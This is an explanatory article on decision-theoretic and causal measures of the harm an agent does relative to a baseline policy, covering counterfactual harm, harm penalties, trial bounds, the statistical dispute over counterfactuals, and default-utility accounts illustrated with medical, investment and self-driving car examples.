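# Measuring the Harm an Agent Can Be Expected to Do, from Its Beliefs, Its Goals and a Baseline Policy

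## Harm from an agent as a shortfall from a baseline

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a doctor, a company or a computer program. One way to measure the harm an agent does is to compare how well off people are under its way of acting with how well off they would have been under another, the baseline. The harm is the shortfall, or how much worse off they are than under the baseline. Someone who also knows what the agent believes and wants can work out what it will probably do, and so estimate the harm before it happens. The baseline comparison comes from moral philosophy, where a widely accepted account holds that an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Statisticians and computer scientists have since expressed it mathematically, usually with medical treatment as their example.

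### One disease, two treatments

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

A *policy* is a rule that sets what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action. Examples are "give everyone treatment 1" and "give treatment 2 to patients under forty and toss a coin for the rest". *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for a stated person or group; here it can be 1 for survival and 0 for death. *Expected utility* is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, which comes to 0.8 for either treatment and 0.5 for no treatment. In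 standard economics, an agent picks whichever policy has the highest expected utility. Such an agent would be indifferent between the two treatments, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors favour treatment 1 because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it.

The probabilities in this calculation come from a *world model*, the agent's beliefs about how outcomes depend on actions. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a world model and a policy together assign a probability to every possible course of events. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) count any probability statement that follows from the agent's model as a belief, such as that a certain decision has an 80% chance of leading to a certain result. They write the model as a *structural causal model*, which consists of equations giving each variable as a function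 of its causes and unobserved factors, along with probabilities for the unobserved factors.

For the two treatments, Richens and colleagues use three unobserved factors, independent of one another. Half of all patients are robust enough to throw off the disease, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The equations for survival are short:

- with no treatment, a patient survives if she is robust;
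- with treatment 1, she survives if she is robust or not resistant;
- with treatment 2, she survives if she is not allergic.

Treatment 1 therefore fails only patients who are both fragile and resistant, who make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all patients. Treatment 2 fails the 20% who are allergic.

What follows mainly uses two operations on these equations. The first, an *intervention*, replaces the equation for a variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Intervening on the treatment differs from looking up what happened to people who had it. If doctors tend to give treatment 2 to sicker patients, the recorded survival rate for treatment 2 will be lower than the rate if everybody received it.

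A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. If a patient had treatment 2 and died, she must have been allergic, but her death doesn't indicate whether she was robust, so the odds of that are still even. If we keep all this fixed and rerun the equations with no treatment, she lives in half of cases. So of all patients given treatment 2, 10% die who would have lived untreated, and another 10% die who would have died anyway. Treatment 1 kills no one who would have lived untreated, since anyone who dies after it was fragile and would have died without it. A randomised trial cannot reveal this difference, because no patient both has a treatment and goes without it, and different equations can produce the same survival rates.

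### What the evaluator has to supply

A measure of harm needs five inputs: a causal model, the agent's policy, a baseline policy, a utility function and a set of probabilities. Richens and colleagues give a shorter list, with a utility function and a default action or policy alongside the causal model. The results of the baseline policy serve as the reference. The baseline may be inaction, a placebo or standard clinical care, and the choice is partly a value judgement. Richens and colleagues use the utility of the person affected, and point out that the agent may be pursuing something else entirely and know nothing of that person's preferences. The probabilities may be the agent's or those of the *evaluator*, whoever is computing the harm, whose beliefs may differ.

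The remaining input is how far gains may offset losses. It is easy to overlook, because ordinary averaging settles it without comment.

### Three measures of harm

Uncertainty comes at two levels. A *world* is a way things might be in general: perhaps the agent's method suits this population, perhaps it doesn't. A *case* is a single patient within a world, with her own unobserved factors. Let L be the loss in one case, meaning utility under the baseline minus utility under the agent's policy, so that a negative L is a gain. Write (x)₊ for max(0, x), the positive part of x, which keeps losses and turns gains into zero. E stands for an average weighted by probability. Three measures differ only in where they take the positive part:

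- *counterfactual harm* = E[(L)₊], with the positive part taken in each case;
- *per-world harm* = E[(E[L | world])₊], with the positive part taken once in each world, after averaging over the cases in it;
- *value shortfall* = E[L], with no positive part at all.

Counterfactual harm is the measure that Richens and colleagues define. The value shortfall is close to what Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call "interventionist" harm. This harm is present when patients with given features can expect less utility from a treatment than from no treatment. "Per-world harm" is a label used here for convenience, not an established term.

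In this example, two worlds, A and B, are equally likely. The baseline policy cures 50% of patients in both. The agent's policy cures 60% in world A and 45% in world B. A cure has utility 1, and any other result has utility 0. Within each world, a patient's result under one policy is independent of her result under the other.

| | World A | World B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured under the baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
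| Cured under the agent's policy | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| Shortfall | −0.10 | 0.05 | **−0.025** |
| Positive part of the shortfall | 0 | 0.05 | **0.025** |
| Cured under the baseline only | 0.20 | 0.275 | **0.2375** |
| Cured under the agent's policy only | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.2625 |

The value shortfall is −0.025, which means that on average the agent cures 25 more patients in every thousand than the baseline. Per-world harm is 0.025, because in one of the two equally likely worlds the agent cures 5 fewer patients in every hundred. Counterfactual harm is 0.2375. In world A, for example, the baseline would cure half of the patients and the agent fails to cure 40% of those, so the harm in that world is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. On average, nearly a quarter of patients miss a cure they would have had under the baseline, even though the agent cures more patients overall. Richens and colleagues prove that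 the difference in expected utility between an action and the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The last line of the table shows this for the example, where 0.2625 − 0.2375 = 0.025.

With the same utility and the same probabilities, counterfactual harm is always at least as large as per-world harm, which is always at least as large as the positive part of the value shortfall. This is because averaging before taking the positive part lets gains cancel losses. If one patient loses 1 and another gains 1, the average loss is 0 and so is its positive part, but taking the positive parts first gives an average of one half. The first inequality follows from applying this reasoning to the cases inside each world, and the second from applying it to the worlds. Sarvet and Stensrud give the simplest instance, in which the outcome is death or survival. The average number of extra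 deaths equals the share of patients a treatment kills minus the share it saves, so it can never exceed the share it kills.

Of the three figures, 0.2375 is the least reliable, since it depends on the independence assumption. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derives limits on such a figure when only the success rates under each policy are known. His lower limit takes the positive part of the shortfall in success rate within each group of people with the same observed features. If worlds replace groups, the lower limit is per-world harm, 0.025, which is correct if the agent never helps some people and hurts others within the same world. The upper limit, 0.45, is correct if the baseline would have cured everyone the agent fails in world A (40%), and the agent fails everyone the baseline would have cured in world B (50%). The independence assumption gives a figure about midway between these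 limits. It is probably too pessimistic for medicine, where healthier people tend to do better under any treatment, but no experiment can directly check whether it is.

The choice of harm measure depends on which losses one thinks can be offset, and by whose gains. The value shortfall lets a cure for one patient offset a missed cure in another. It also lets success in world A offset failure in world B, although only one of those worlds is real and patients in B get nothing from what would have happened in A. Per-world harm allows offsets between patients but not between worlds. Counterfactual harm allows neither, so it finds harm in almost any policy that changes who recovers. Kallus gives an example in which each person's results under the old and new policies are two independent coin tosses, so the average effect is zero but a quarter of people are worse off. He concludes that nobody can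 honestly call such a change harmless, though one can agree and still think the change acceptable.

The value shortfall depends as much on the evaluator's probabilities as on the rule for offsetting. Given the same cure rates, an evaluator who thinks world B is more than twice as likely as world A will find a positive shortfall.

### Regret, blame and mere change

*Regret* is the shortfall from the best policy available, whereas harm is the shortfall from a baseline, so two actions with the same regret can differ in harm. In the example with two treatments, a doctor who could see all three unobserved factors would lose only the 4% of patients who are fragile, resistant and allergic. Measured against her 96% survival rate, each treatment has a regret of 0.16. Measured against no treatment, treatment 1 has a counterfactual harm of zero and treatment 2 has a counterfactual harm of 0.1. Richens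 and colleagues make a related objection to the definition in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022), under which treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Some of those who die after treatment 1 would have survived treatment 2, and Richens and colleagues would rather call that a smaller benefit, not a harm, though they accept that the stricter comparison may suit a doctor who can see what each patient needs. Some papers use "regret" differently. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) measures regret from a baseline policy, which makes it a value shortfall in the sense used here.

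*Blame* depends on what the agent knew, intended and owed to others. Suppose a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a sick man untreated and he dies. If the baseline is no treatment, the passer-by does no harm, but Richens and colleagues remark that the failure to help may still be reprehensible. Sarvet and Stensrud describe a treatment that does as well on average as the alternative but leaves some patients worse off than they would have been. A doctor who prescribes it meets the due standard of care but still causes counterfactual harm to those patients.

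*Mere change* is the difference between before and after, whatever caused it. Richens and colleagues imagine an automated assistant that manages money for an investor, Alice, where the default is to leave her investment alone. If the market falls and she loses $100, an assistant that left the investment alone has done her no harm. If it had multiplied her stake by twenty, she would have lost $2,000, and the harm would be the extra $1,900. A measure based only on Alice's losses would also attribute the fall in the market to the assistant.

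### Probability and severity

When the only outcomes are cure and no cure, every harmed patient loses 1, so the probability of harm equals the expected harm. With more than two outcomes, the two can differ. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a tuberculosis example with six outcomes, scored from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection (score 4). Strong antibiotics cure half of them with side effects (score 5) and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant form (score 2). Expected utility is 3.5 either way, so the value shortfall is zero, yet the antibiotics harm between a third and a half of the patients. This probability of harm would be the same if drug resistance were only slightly worse than latent infection. Each harmed patient drops from 4 to 2, so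 multiplying the probability by this loss of 2 points gives an expected counterfactual harm of between two thirds of a point and one point.

Multiplying probability by severity can also hide differences that matter. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1 unit of utility and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100 units both have an expected harm of 0.1. Many people would treat them very differently, particularly if the 100 units stand for something irreversible. Under the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, which Beckers and colleagues quote, regulators should consider "both the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence". They can't do that if an evaluator reports only the product.

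## Counterfactual harm: comparing each case with what would have happened

Counterfactual harm quantifies what philosophers call the *counterfactual comparative account*. On this account, an act harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody done it. A vaccination that hurts for a minute but prevents measles is therefore a benefit.

Some rival accounts define harm without comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Elizabeth Harman holds that to harm someone is to cause them pain, disease, disability, death or a similarly bad state. Richens and colleagues reply that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though owning the other half is not a bad state. Matthew Hanser counts any loss of a basic good as harm, whatever its cause. Richens and colleagues object that his account cannot distinguish deaths caused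 by doctors from deaths caused by diseases.

A calculation has to specify what the agent would have done instead, which "had nobody done it" leaves open. Richens and colleagues therefore compare the act with a *default action*, the one the baseline policy prescribes in that situation. Whether withholding a treatment is harm or only a failure to help, for instance, depends on the default. The simple comparison also implies that a thief does no harm by robbing someone moments before another thief would have. Richens and colleagues deal with that case by following only some of the causal paths.

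### The formula

Richens and colleagues call the causal model, the utility function and the default action together a *harm query*. Suppose an agent took action a with a patient whose known features are x, and the outcome was y. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × (U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))₊

The terms have these meanings:

- ā is the default action, and y\* is an outcome it might have had for this same patient. The sum runs over all such outcomes.
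- P(y\* | a, x, y) is the probability of y\*, given everything that did happen. It comes from rerunning the equations with ā in place of a.
- U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y) is how much better off the patient would have been.
- The positive part,₊, sets the term to zero if she would have been no better off.

The quantity h measures harm in hindsight. Before acting, the agent doesn't know the outcome y, so it averages h over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the expected counterfactual harm, E[(L)₊]. Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the benefit.

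In the example with two treatments, a patient who dies after treatment 2 would have had a 50% chance of living without treatment, so the harm in hindsight is 0.5. A fifth of patients given treatment 2 die, so the expected harm is 0.1, as found earlier. For treatment 1, the harm in hindsight and the expected harm are both zero.

| | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
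|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Treatment 2 saves more of the patients who would have died without treatment, but it kills some who would have recovered on their own. The last column shows the gain in survival over no treatment. An agent that considers only this gain will accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

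### Penalising harm

Richens and colleagues make an agent averse to harm by having it maximise expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ sets the strength of the aversion. Harm already reduces expected utility once, so it takes 1 + λ units of benefit to offset one unit of harm. With λ = 2, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. Treatment 2 would match treatment 1's score only if the allergy affected 10% of patients instead of 20%, which would raise its survival rate to 90%.

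Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In the example of Alice's automated assistant, her investment of $80 returns $100 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever the market yields, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. The trade cannot leave Alice worse off, yet an assistant that maximises the average return minus a multiple of its variance, the square of the standard deviation, never makes it. Such an assistant multiplies the investment if its aversion to risk is weak and cancels it if the aversion is strong. It penalises swings in the market as though it had caused them, and the trade does not reduce those swings. An assistant averse to harm never cancels the investment, but multiplies it by 20 when λ is below about 12 and makes the trade when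 λ is higher.

### Why scoring outcomes alone can fail

The penalty requires a causal model, which designers might hope to avoid. They could, for example, give a death after treatment 2 a lower score than a death after treatment 1, and so build the harm into an ordinary score. Richens and colleagues argue that no such score is safe in all conditions. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The agent maximises the average of a score that depends only on its action, the circumstances and the outcome. They call this a factual objective. Expected utility is one, and so are the objectives of standard machine learning.
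2. The score stays the same when conditions change, although the agent may learn afresh how likely each outcome has become.
3. The person affected cares how things turn out. For the default action and two others, the best result of any one is better for her than the worst result of any other.
4. Conditions can change in any way that alters how outcomes respond to actions.

After some such change, maximising the score can lead to a *strictly harmful* action. An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

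The proof changes how often actions cause harm without changing their success rates. Suppose the survival rate is 50% with drug P, drug Q or no drug, and that giving no drug is the default. In a northern population, 40% of patients would survive untreated but die if they took P, compared with 10% in a southern population. For Q, the share is 25% in both. Because each drug has the same survival rate in both populations, any factual objective gives it the same average score in both. To avoid needless harm, the agent would have to prefer Q in the north and P in the south, but the same pair of scores can't produce both preferences.

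This argument assumes that the agent must choose between P and Q. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for every factual objective, but a score that always favours the default action is an exception. It never leads to a strictly harmful choice, because the default has zero harm by definition and no action can have less. An agent with this score would be of little use, since it would never benefit anyone either. Their separate result, that maximising the person's own expected utility can be strictly harmful, applies only when two actions tie exactly for the highest expected utility and the agent picks the more harmful one. Neither result indicates how likely a damaging change is.

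An agent that maximises expected utility minus λ times harm never takes a strictly harmful action, because the alternative would always score higher. This guarantee depends on the agent having the right causal model. In the example, the agent would have to know whether it was in the north or the south, which it could not work out from survival rates alone.

### An experiment with drug doses

Richens and colleagues tried the penalty on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took a model from an earlier analysis that pooled randomised trials. For each daily dose, the model predicts how far a patient's score will fall on a standard scale of psychotic symptoms, and it includes random variation in response to the drug. They used the fall in the score as the utility and a dose of zero as the default, then found the best dose for three values of λ.

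The best dose is 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0 and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the top of the range, small gains in effect come with large increases in harm. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower dose can halve the expected harm with 0.2% less improvement in symptoms, and a still lower dose can cut the harm by 90% with 2% less improvement.

The harm these percentages describe is small. With the published formula and parameters, the most effective dose brings an average improvement of about 10.4 points and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Cutting the harm by 90% therefore lowers it by less than 0.005 points and reduces the improvement by about 0.2 points, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 40. Richens and colleagues defend large values of λ by arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

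The harm figure also depends on the model's assumption that the part of a patient's change in symptoms not caused by the drug is the same at every dose. That part therefore cancels out of the comparison. If it varied from dose to dose, more patients would by chance do worse on the drug than off it, and the expected harm would be higher.

### What trials can establish

No trial can check an assumption of this kind, because each patient has only one of the two results. A trial can still narrow down the harm. Suppose the outcome is survival or death, b is the survival rate under the baseline, and t is the survival rate with the treatment. Let k be the unknown share of patients who would survive under the baseline but die with the treatment. Once k is set, the two survival rates determine the size of every other group:

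| | Survives with treatment | Dies with treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives under baseline | b − k | k | b |
| Dies under baseline | t − b + k | 1 − t − k | 1 − b |
| Total | t | 1 − t | 1 |

No group can have a negative size. The top row therefore requires k to be at least 0 and at most b, and the second row requires it to be at least b − t and at most 1 − t. Together, these conditions give

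max(0, b − t) ≤ k ≤ min(b, 1 − t).

If survival has utility 1 and death 0, k is the expected counterfactual harm. Every value of k in the range fits the trial results equally well. A larger trial would measure b and t more precisely, but it would not narrow the range they imply. In the example with two treatments, b = 0.5 and t = 0.8, so the harm of either treatment lies between 0 and 0.2. The actual harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

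When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit in place of the harm. This guarantees that the agent never accepts more harm for a given benefit than λ allows. But the upper limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so the agent would again be indifferent between the treatments the measure was meant to distinguish. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, similarly choose the policy that does least badly against a comparison policy when the unknown shares take their worst possible values. When they applied this to right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring very ill patients, the resulting rule for whom to treat depended on whether the comparison policy was to treat everyone, no one or exactly the right patients.

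Stronger assumptions narrow the range. According to *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026), one option is to assume that the treatment affects everyone in the same direction, and another is to use data from outside the trial. But assuming that the treatment never hurts anyone sets the harm to zero without measuring anything.

A more basic obstacle is that success rates do not always determine average counterfactual harm. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Koch and Imai about scores that depend on what would have happened under each option. Success rates determine the average of such a score in every population only if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. Counterfactual harm is not such a sum, because it depends on two outcomes together, that the patient died and that the patient would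 have lived under the other option. When there are only two options, every score that is such a sum ranks policies exactly as some ordinary utility would. So if an evaluator comparing a treatment with a baseline wants harm to affect the ranking in a way that no ordinary utility could, they must rely on a quantity that success rates do not determine.

### The dispute over acting on counterfactual harm

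Some statisticians reject the whole approach. Dawid and Senn (2023) wrote *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* in response to proposals by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators. They called it "dangerously misguided" to care about both the outcome that occurs and one that nobody can observe, and predicted that doing so would lead to real harm. Sarvet and Stensrud object that there is no direct evidence that patients fall into fixed groups, such as those whom a treatment would kill and those whom it would save. They also question giving harm extra weight, because a doctor who gives a life-saving drug and a doctor who withholds a lethal one have each saved a life, yet such a rule treats only giving a drug as doing something.

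Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show how the extra weight can favour the option with worse results. A player faces a game with a one-in-six chance of death and may switch to one with a one-in-seven chance. If the two games are independent, switching has a 6/42 chance (1/6 × 6/7) of saving him and a 5/42 chance (5/6 × 1/7) of killing him when he would otherwise have lived. If a death caused counts twice as much as a life saved, switching scores 6/42 − 2 × 5/42 = −4/42, so he should stay with the more dangerous game.

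This is the harm-averse objective with λ = 1, and any λ above 0.2 leads to the same choice. With a λ this large, the player stays with whichever game is the baseline, even if the other is safer. The theorem about strictly harmful actions does not prevent this, because it never rules out accepting a lower survival rate in return for less harm.

Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating each player's chance of survival as his outcome. Switching then raises everyone's chance from 5/6 to 6/7 and harms nobody. They average over luck before taking the positive part, much as per-world harm averages over cases.

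Gelman and Mikhaeil don't want to do this everywhere, however. Suppose that one snakebite antidote fails the one-sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails the one-seventh who have an unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as in roulette, but switching antidotes would kill particular people because of something about them, and here they think the extra weight on harm may make sense. A fixed trait isn't always enough to justify that weight, though. If a company could choose between losing the customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by 6 and those whose numbers are divisible by 7, Gelman and Mikhaeil would treat the loss as luck. A causal model can't distinguish the roulette from the snakebite, because the same equations describe both. The evaluator has to judge whether the unobserved factors are traits that matter morally or just chance.

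Sawant and Stensrud add a third option to their tuberculosis example to show a problem of consistency. It leaves five sixths of patients with a score of 3 and completely cures the rest, who score 6. Its average score is the same as for the other two options. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics are at least as likely to leave a patient better off as worse off. The same is true of the third option compared with strong antibiotics. Yet at least two thirds of patients do worse on the third option than with no treatment. A doctor who always prefers the option more likely to leave the patient better off can therefore approve a switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and another from strong antibiotics to the third option, but reject a direct switch from no treatment to the third option.

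Koch and colleagues reply that the inconsistency comes from ranking treatments by their actual results alone. They prove that preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they concern whole cases, each made up of the chosen action and what every available action would have led to. A doctor who compares all three tuberculosis treatments at once, using a single score that covers what each would have done, cannot have circular preferences. However, her ranking of two treatments may depend on which third treatment is available. The proof shows that someone can weigh harm in this way consistently, but it gives no reason to do so.

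They also criticise the proposal to average over luck first. It requires extending a rule stated for survival and death to cover chances of survival, and there are many ways to do that. One extension compares the chances to see which is higher, and it favours the safer game of roulette. Another multiplies the chances together. It gives the same results as the first whenever every chance is 0 or 1, but it favours the more dangerous game.

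Their answer on roulette is that a preference can be absurd in one setting and sensible in another. An earlier version of their paper gave the example of a physician who might reasonably prefer standard care to a new treatment with better average results, in keeping with the principle "do no harm". Mikhaeil (2026), in *The Application Matters*, replied that medical ethics doesn't support this reading. The phrase "first, do no harm" isn't in the Hippocratic Oath. Mikhaeil follows a 2005 paper by Cedric Smith that traces it to Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician. Taken literally, the phrase would forbid almost every effective treatment. The closest passage in the Hippocratic writings is an instruction to physicians to help, or at least to do no harm. Mikhaeil reads that as a commitment to respect each patient, not as a formula for weighing deaths caused against lives saved.

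In the August 2026 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues apply the roulette numbers to a bail hearing, although their introduction still appeals to "do no harm". A judge can release a defendant or impose cash bail. About 83% of defendants avoid rearrest before trial if released, and about 86% do if bail is imposed. If the two results are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm state coercion causes than to the crimes it prevents, and so prefer release. That seems right, but it doesn't show that counterfactuals are needed. An ordinary utility function that subtracts a fixed amount for imposing bail leads to the same decision, and it also counts the burden on defendants for whom bail makes no difference to rearrest.

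Koch and colleagues conclude that statisticians should leave the choice of utility to whoever makes the decision. Mikhaeil would leave the trade-off to the patient and have statisticians provide better estimates of benefits and risks. If a patient asks how likely a treatment is to kill her when she would otherwise have lived, a trial can only narrow that probability to a range.

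## Harm as a fall below a default level, for one person and for many

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost them anyway, so on the counterfactual comparative account Alice has done him no harm. Philosophers call such cases *preemption*, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives the example of a drone that bombs a camp mistaken for a rebel base and kills the refugees living there, whom rebels in a neighbouring camp were about to massacre. It seems clear that the drone harmed the refugees, although they would have died anyway.

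If a theft did no harm whenever someone else would otherwise have committed it, two thieves could each make the other's thefts harmless. Counterfactual accounts of harm face this objection, but Adam Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, still calls them dominant and thinks that objections from special cases have limited force. Others have tried to repair or replace the counterfactual account.

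### Following only some of the causal paths

The formula for counterfactual harm reruns the equations with the default action and lets everything else adjust. In the golf club theft, Eve steals if Alice doesn't, and Bob keeps his clubs only if neither steals. If Alice steals but her default action is not to steal, Eve steals in the rerun. Bob's utility is 0 in both cases, so the harm is zero.

Richens and colleagues therefore also define a *path-specific harm*. The evaluator selects some of the causal paths from the act to the outcome, and replaces the act with the default action along those paths only. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, and it also affects him by making Eve's theft unnecessary. If the evaluator leaves out the path through Eve, she still steals nothing in the rerun, so Bob keeps his clubs and the *direct harm* is 1. The *total harm*, which includes every path, is still zero.

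The evaluator has to choose between direct harm and total harm, because the equations don't determine which to use. Richens and colleagues show this with two stories. In one, Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1 from him, which stops Eve from stealing both dollars. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The same equations describe both stories, with a utility of 2 if Bob is left alone, 1 for what Alice does to him and 0 for what Eve would have done. In each story, the direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob in order to stop Eve.

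That verdict seems right in both cases, but the evaluator reached it by moral judgement and then picked the paths to match. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues regard the freedom as normal, because anyone who measures the effect of a treatment also has to specify the baseline and the paths.

Direct harm is also hard to measure. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) consider a drug that affects health directly and also through its toxicity. They ask what share of patients each path leaves worse off. In their example, the direct effect harms half of the patients and the toxicity path benefits them by the same amount, while the reverse is true for the other half. The total harm is zero, but the direct harm and the indirect harm are both 50%. Separating them requires knowing how each patient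 would do on the drug with the toxicity she would have had off it, which no trial can observe. Strong assumptions can supply the average of that result, but the success rate is 50% in every condition. If the two groups can't be told apart, those rates are consistent with each kind of harm being anywhere from 0 to 50%.

Another proposal, which draws on a suggestion by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that Alice and Eve harm Bob together. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue in *Plural harm* that two leading versions of this idea are fatally flawed. Even a sound version would leave open how much of the harm to attribute to Alice.

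### A default utility and a test for causes

Beckers and colleagues change the definition itself. They take a causal model, give each outcome a utility for the person concerned, and add a *default utility*, a level of welfare below which an outcome counts as harm. Norms and expectations set this level, and people can disagree about it. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome has a lower utility than the default.
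- The act caused that outcome. More exactly, there is some alternative act and some better outcome such that doing this act rather than the alternative caused this outcome rather than the better one.

The default condition separates harming from failing to benefit. If a friend decides not to give Bob golf clubs, the decision causes him to have none, but he had no reason to expect any, so he is not below his default. The causal condition rules out harm when nobody could have brought the person up to the default. A surgeon who gives a dying patient the only relief available leaves the patient well short of good health, but does not harm her, because no alternative would have done better.

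"Caused" has a technical meaning here, which Halpern worked out in earlier research on *actual causes*. To test whether an act caused an outcome, we replace the act with an alternative and rerun the equations, and we may hold any of the other variables at their actual values. The act was an actual cause if the outcome changes for at least one choice of variables to hold. The act and the outcome must also have happened, and the cause must contain no superfluous parts. In the golf club theft, Eve did not steal anything. If we hold that fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob has his clubs. So Alice caused the loss, and since a person can expect to keep his own property, she harmed Bob.

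The calculation is the same as for direct harm, except that any choice of paths that reveals a better outcome will do, so the evaluator has to choose the variables but not the paths. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. If the model has variables only for the heart attack, the cannonball's impact and the death, the heart attack fails the test, because the cannonball did hit him and holding that fixed leaves him dead. The model also needs a variable for whether the cannonball *kills* him. It didn't, so holding that fixed and removing the heart attack leaves him alive.

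### An autonomous car and a safety fence

Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car on a motorway. It will hit the stationary car in eight seconds, and its designers assume that Bob, the driver, needs ten seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him much more severely. Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

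| | What happened | Car does nothing | Car does nothing, with "no collision" held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the fence | Yes | No | No |
| Hits the stationary car | No | Yes | No |
| Bob's utility | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

If the default is that Bob escapes injury, his utility of 0.5 is below the default level. The last column shows that steering into the fence, rather than doing nothing, caused his utility to be 0.5 rather than 1, so the car harmed him.

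Many people will find this odd, because the car did the better of the two things it could do. Beckers and colleagues accommodate that reaction with an optional third condition, under which an act does *strict harm* only if the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would have been at least as good for the victim. Here it would have been worse, so the manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but was justified. Bob disagrees, claiming that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt. If he is right, the model must include alerting him as a third possible action, and compared with that action the car did him strict harm. The dispute then depends on how Bob would have reacted, which the definition cannot settle but someone could investigate.

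The last column of the table has a more serious problem, since it describes a car that drives straight at an obstacle and doesn't hit it. Richens and colleagues argue that allowing such combinations finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, and then suppose that the officer attempts the rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. By this reasoning the officer harmed him, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

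Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case in which an officer commands two soldiers, one of them a spy who does the opposite of what he orders. They accept that the test can give the wrong answer there, and regard this as an unsolved problem about causation in general, which judgements about what is normal or permitted might help to solve. This is a drawback, because their account was supposed to need fewer such judgements than picking paths does.

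### How much harm

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues turn the definition into an amount. Let u be the utility of what happened, d the default utility, and u′ the utility of a better outcome that the causal test reveals. The harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

with the largest value taken if there are several such outcomes. The smaller of d and u′ appears because nobody can claim more than the default, or more than was possible. Suppose a waiter can expect a $20 tip on a $100 bill, and each dollar is worth 0.01. A customer who tips $1 when she has only $5 in her wallet does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30, any tip of $20 or more would do no harm, although $30 would be best for the waiter.

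By hitting the fence, the car does Bob a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing would also have done him a harm of 0.5, because his utility would have been 0 and the best alternative under the test is 0.5, from hitting the fence. If hitting the fence had left him with a utility of 0.4, the harm would have been 0.6 for hitting the fence and 0.4 for doing nothing, so a car that minimised harm would have chosen the worse crash. The condition for strict harm prevents this by setting the harm of hitting the fence to zero. Beckers and colleagues leave that condition out of their quantitative definition because they say it rarely matters, but it matters in their own leading example.

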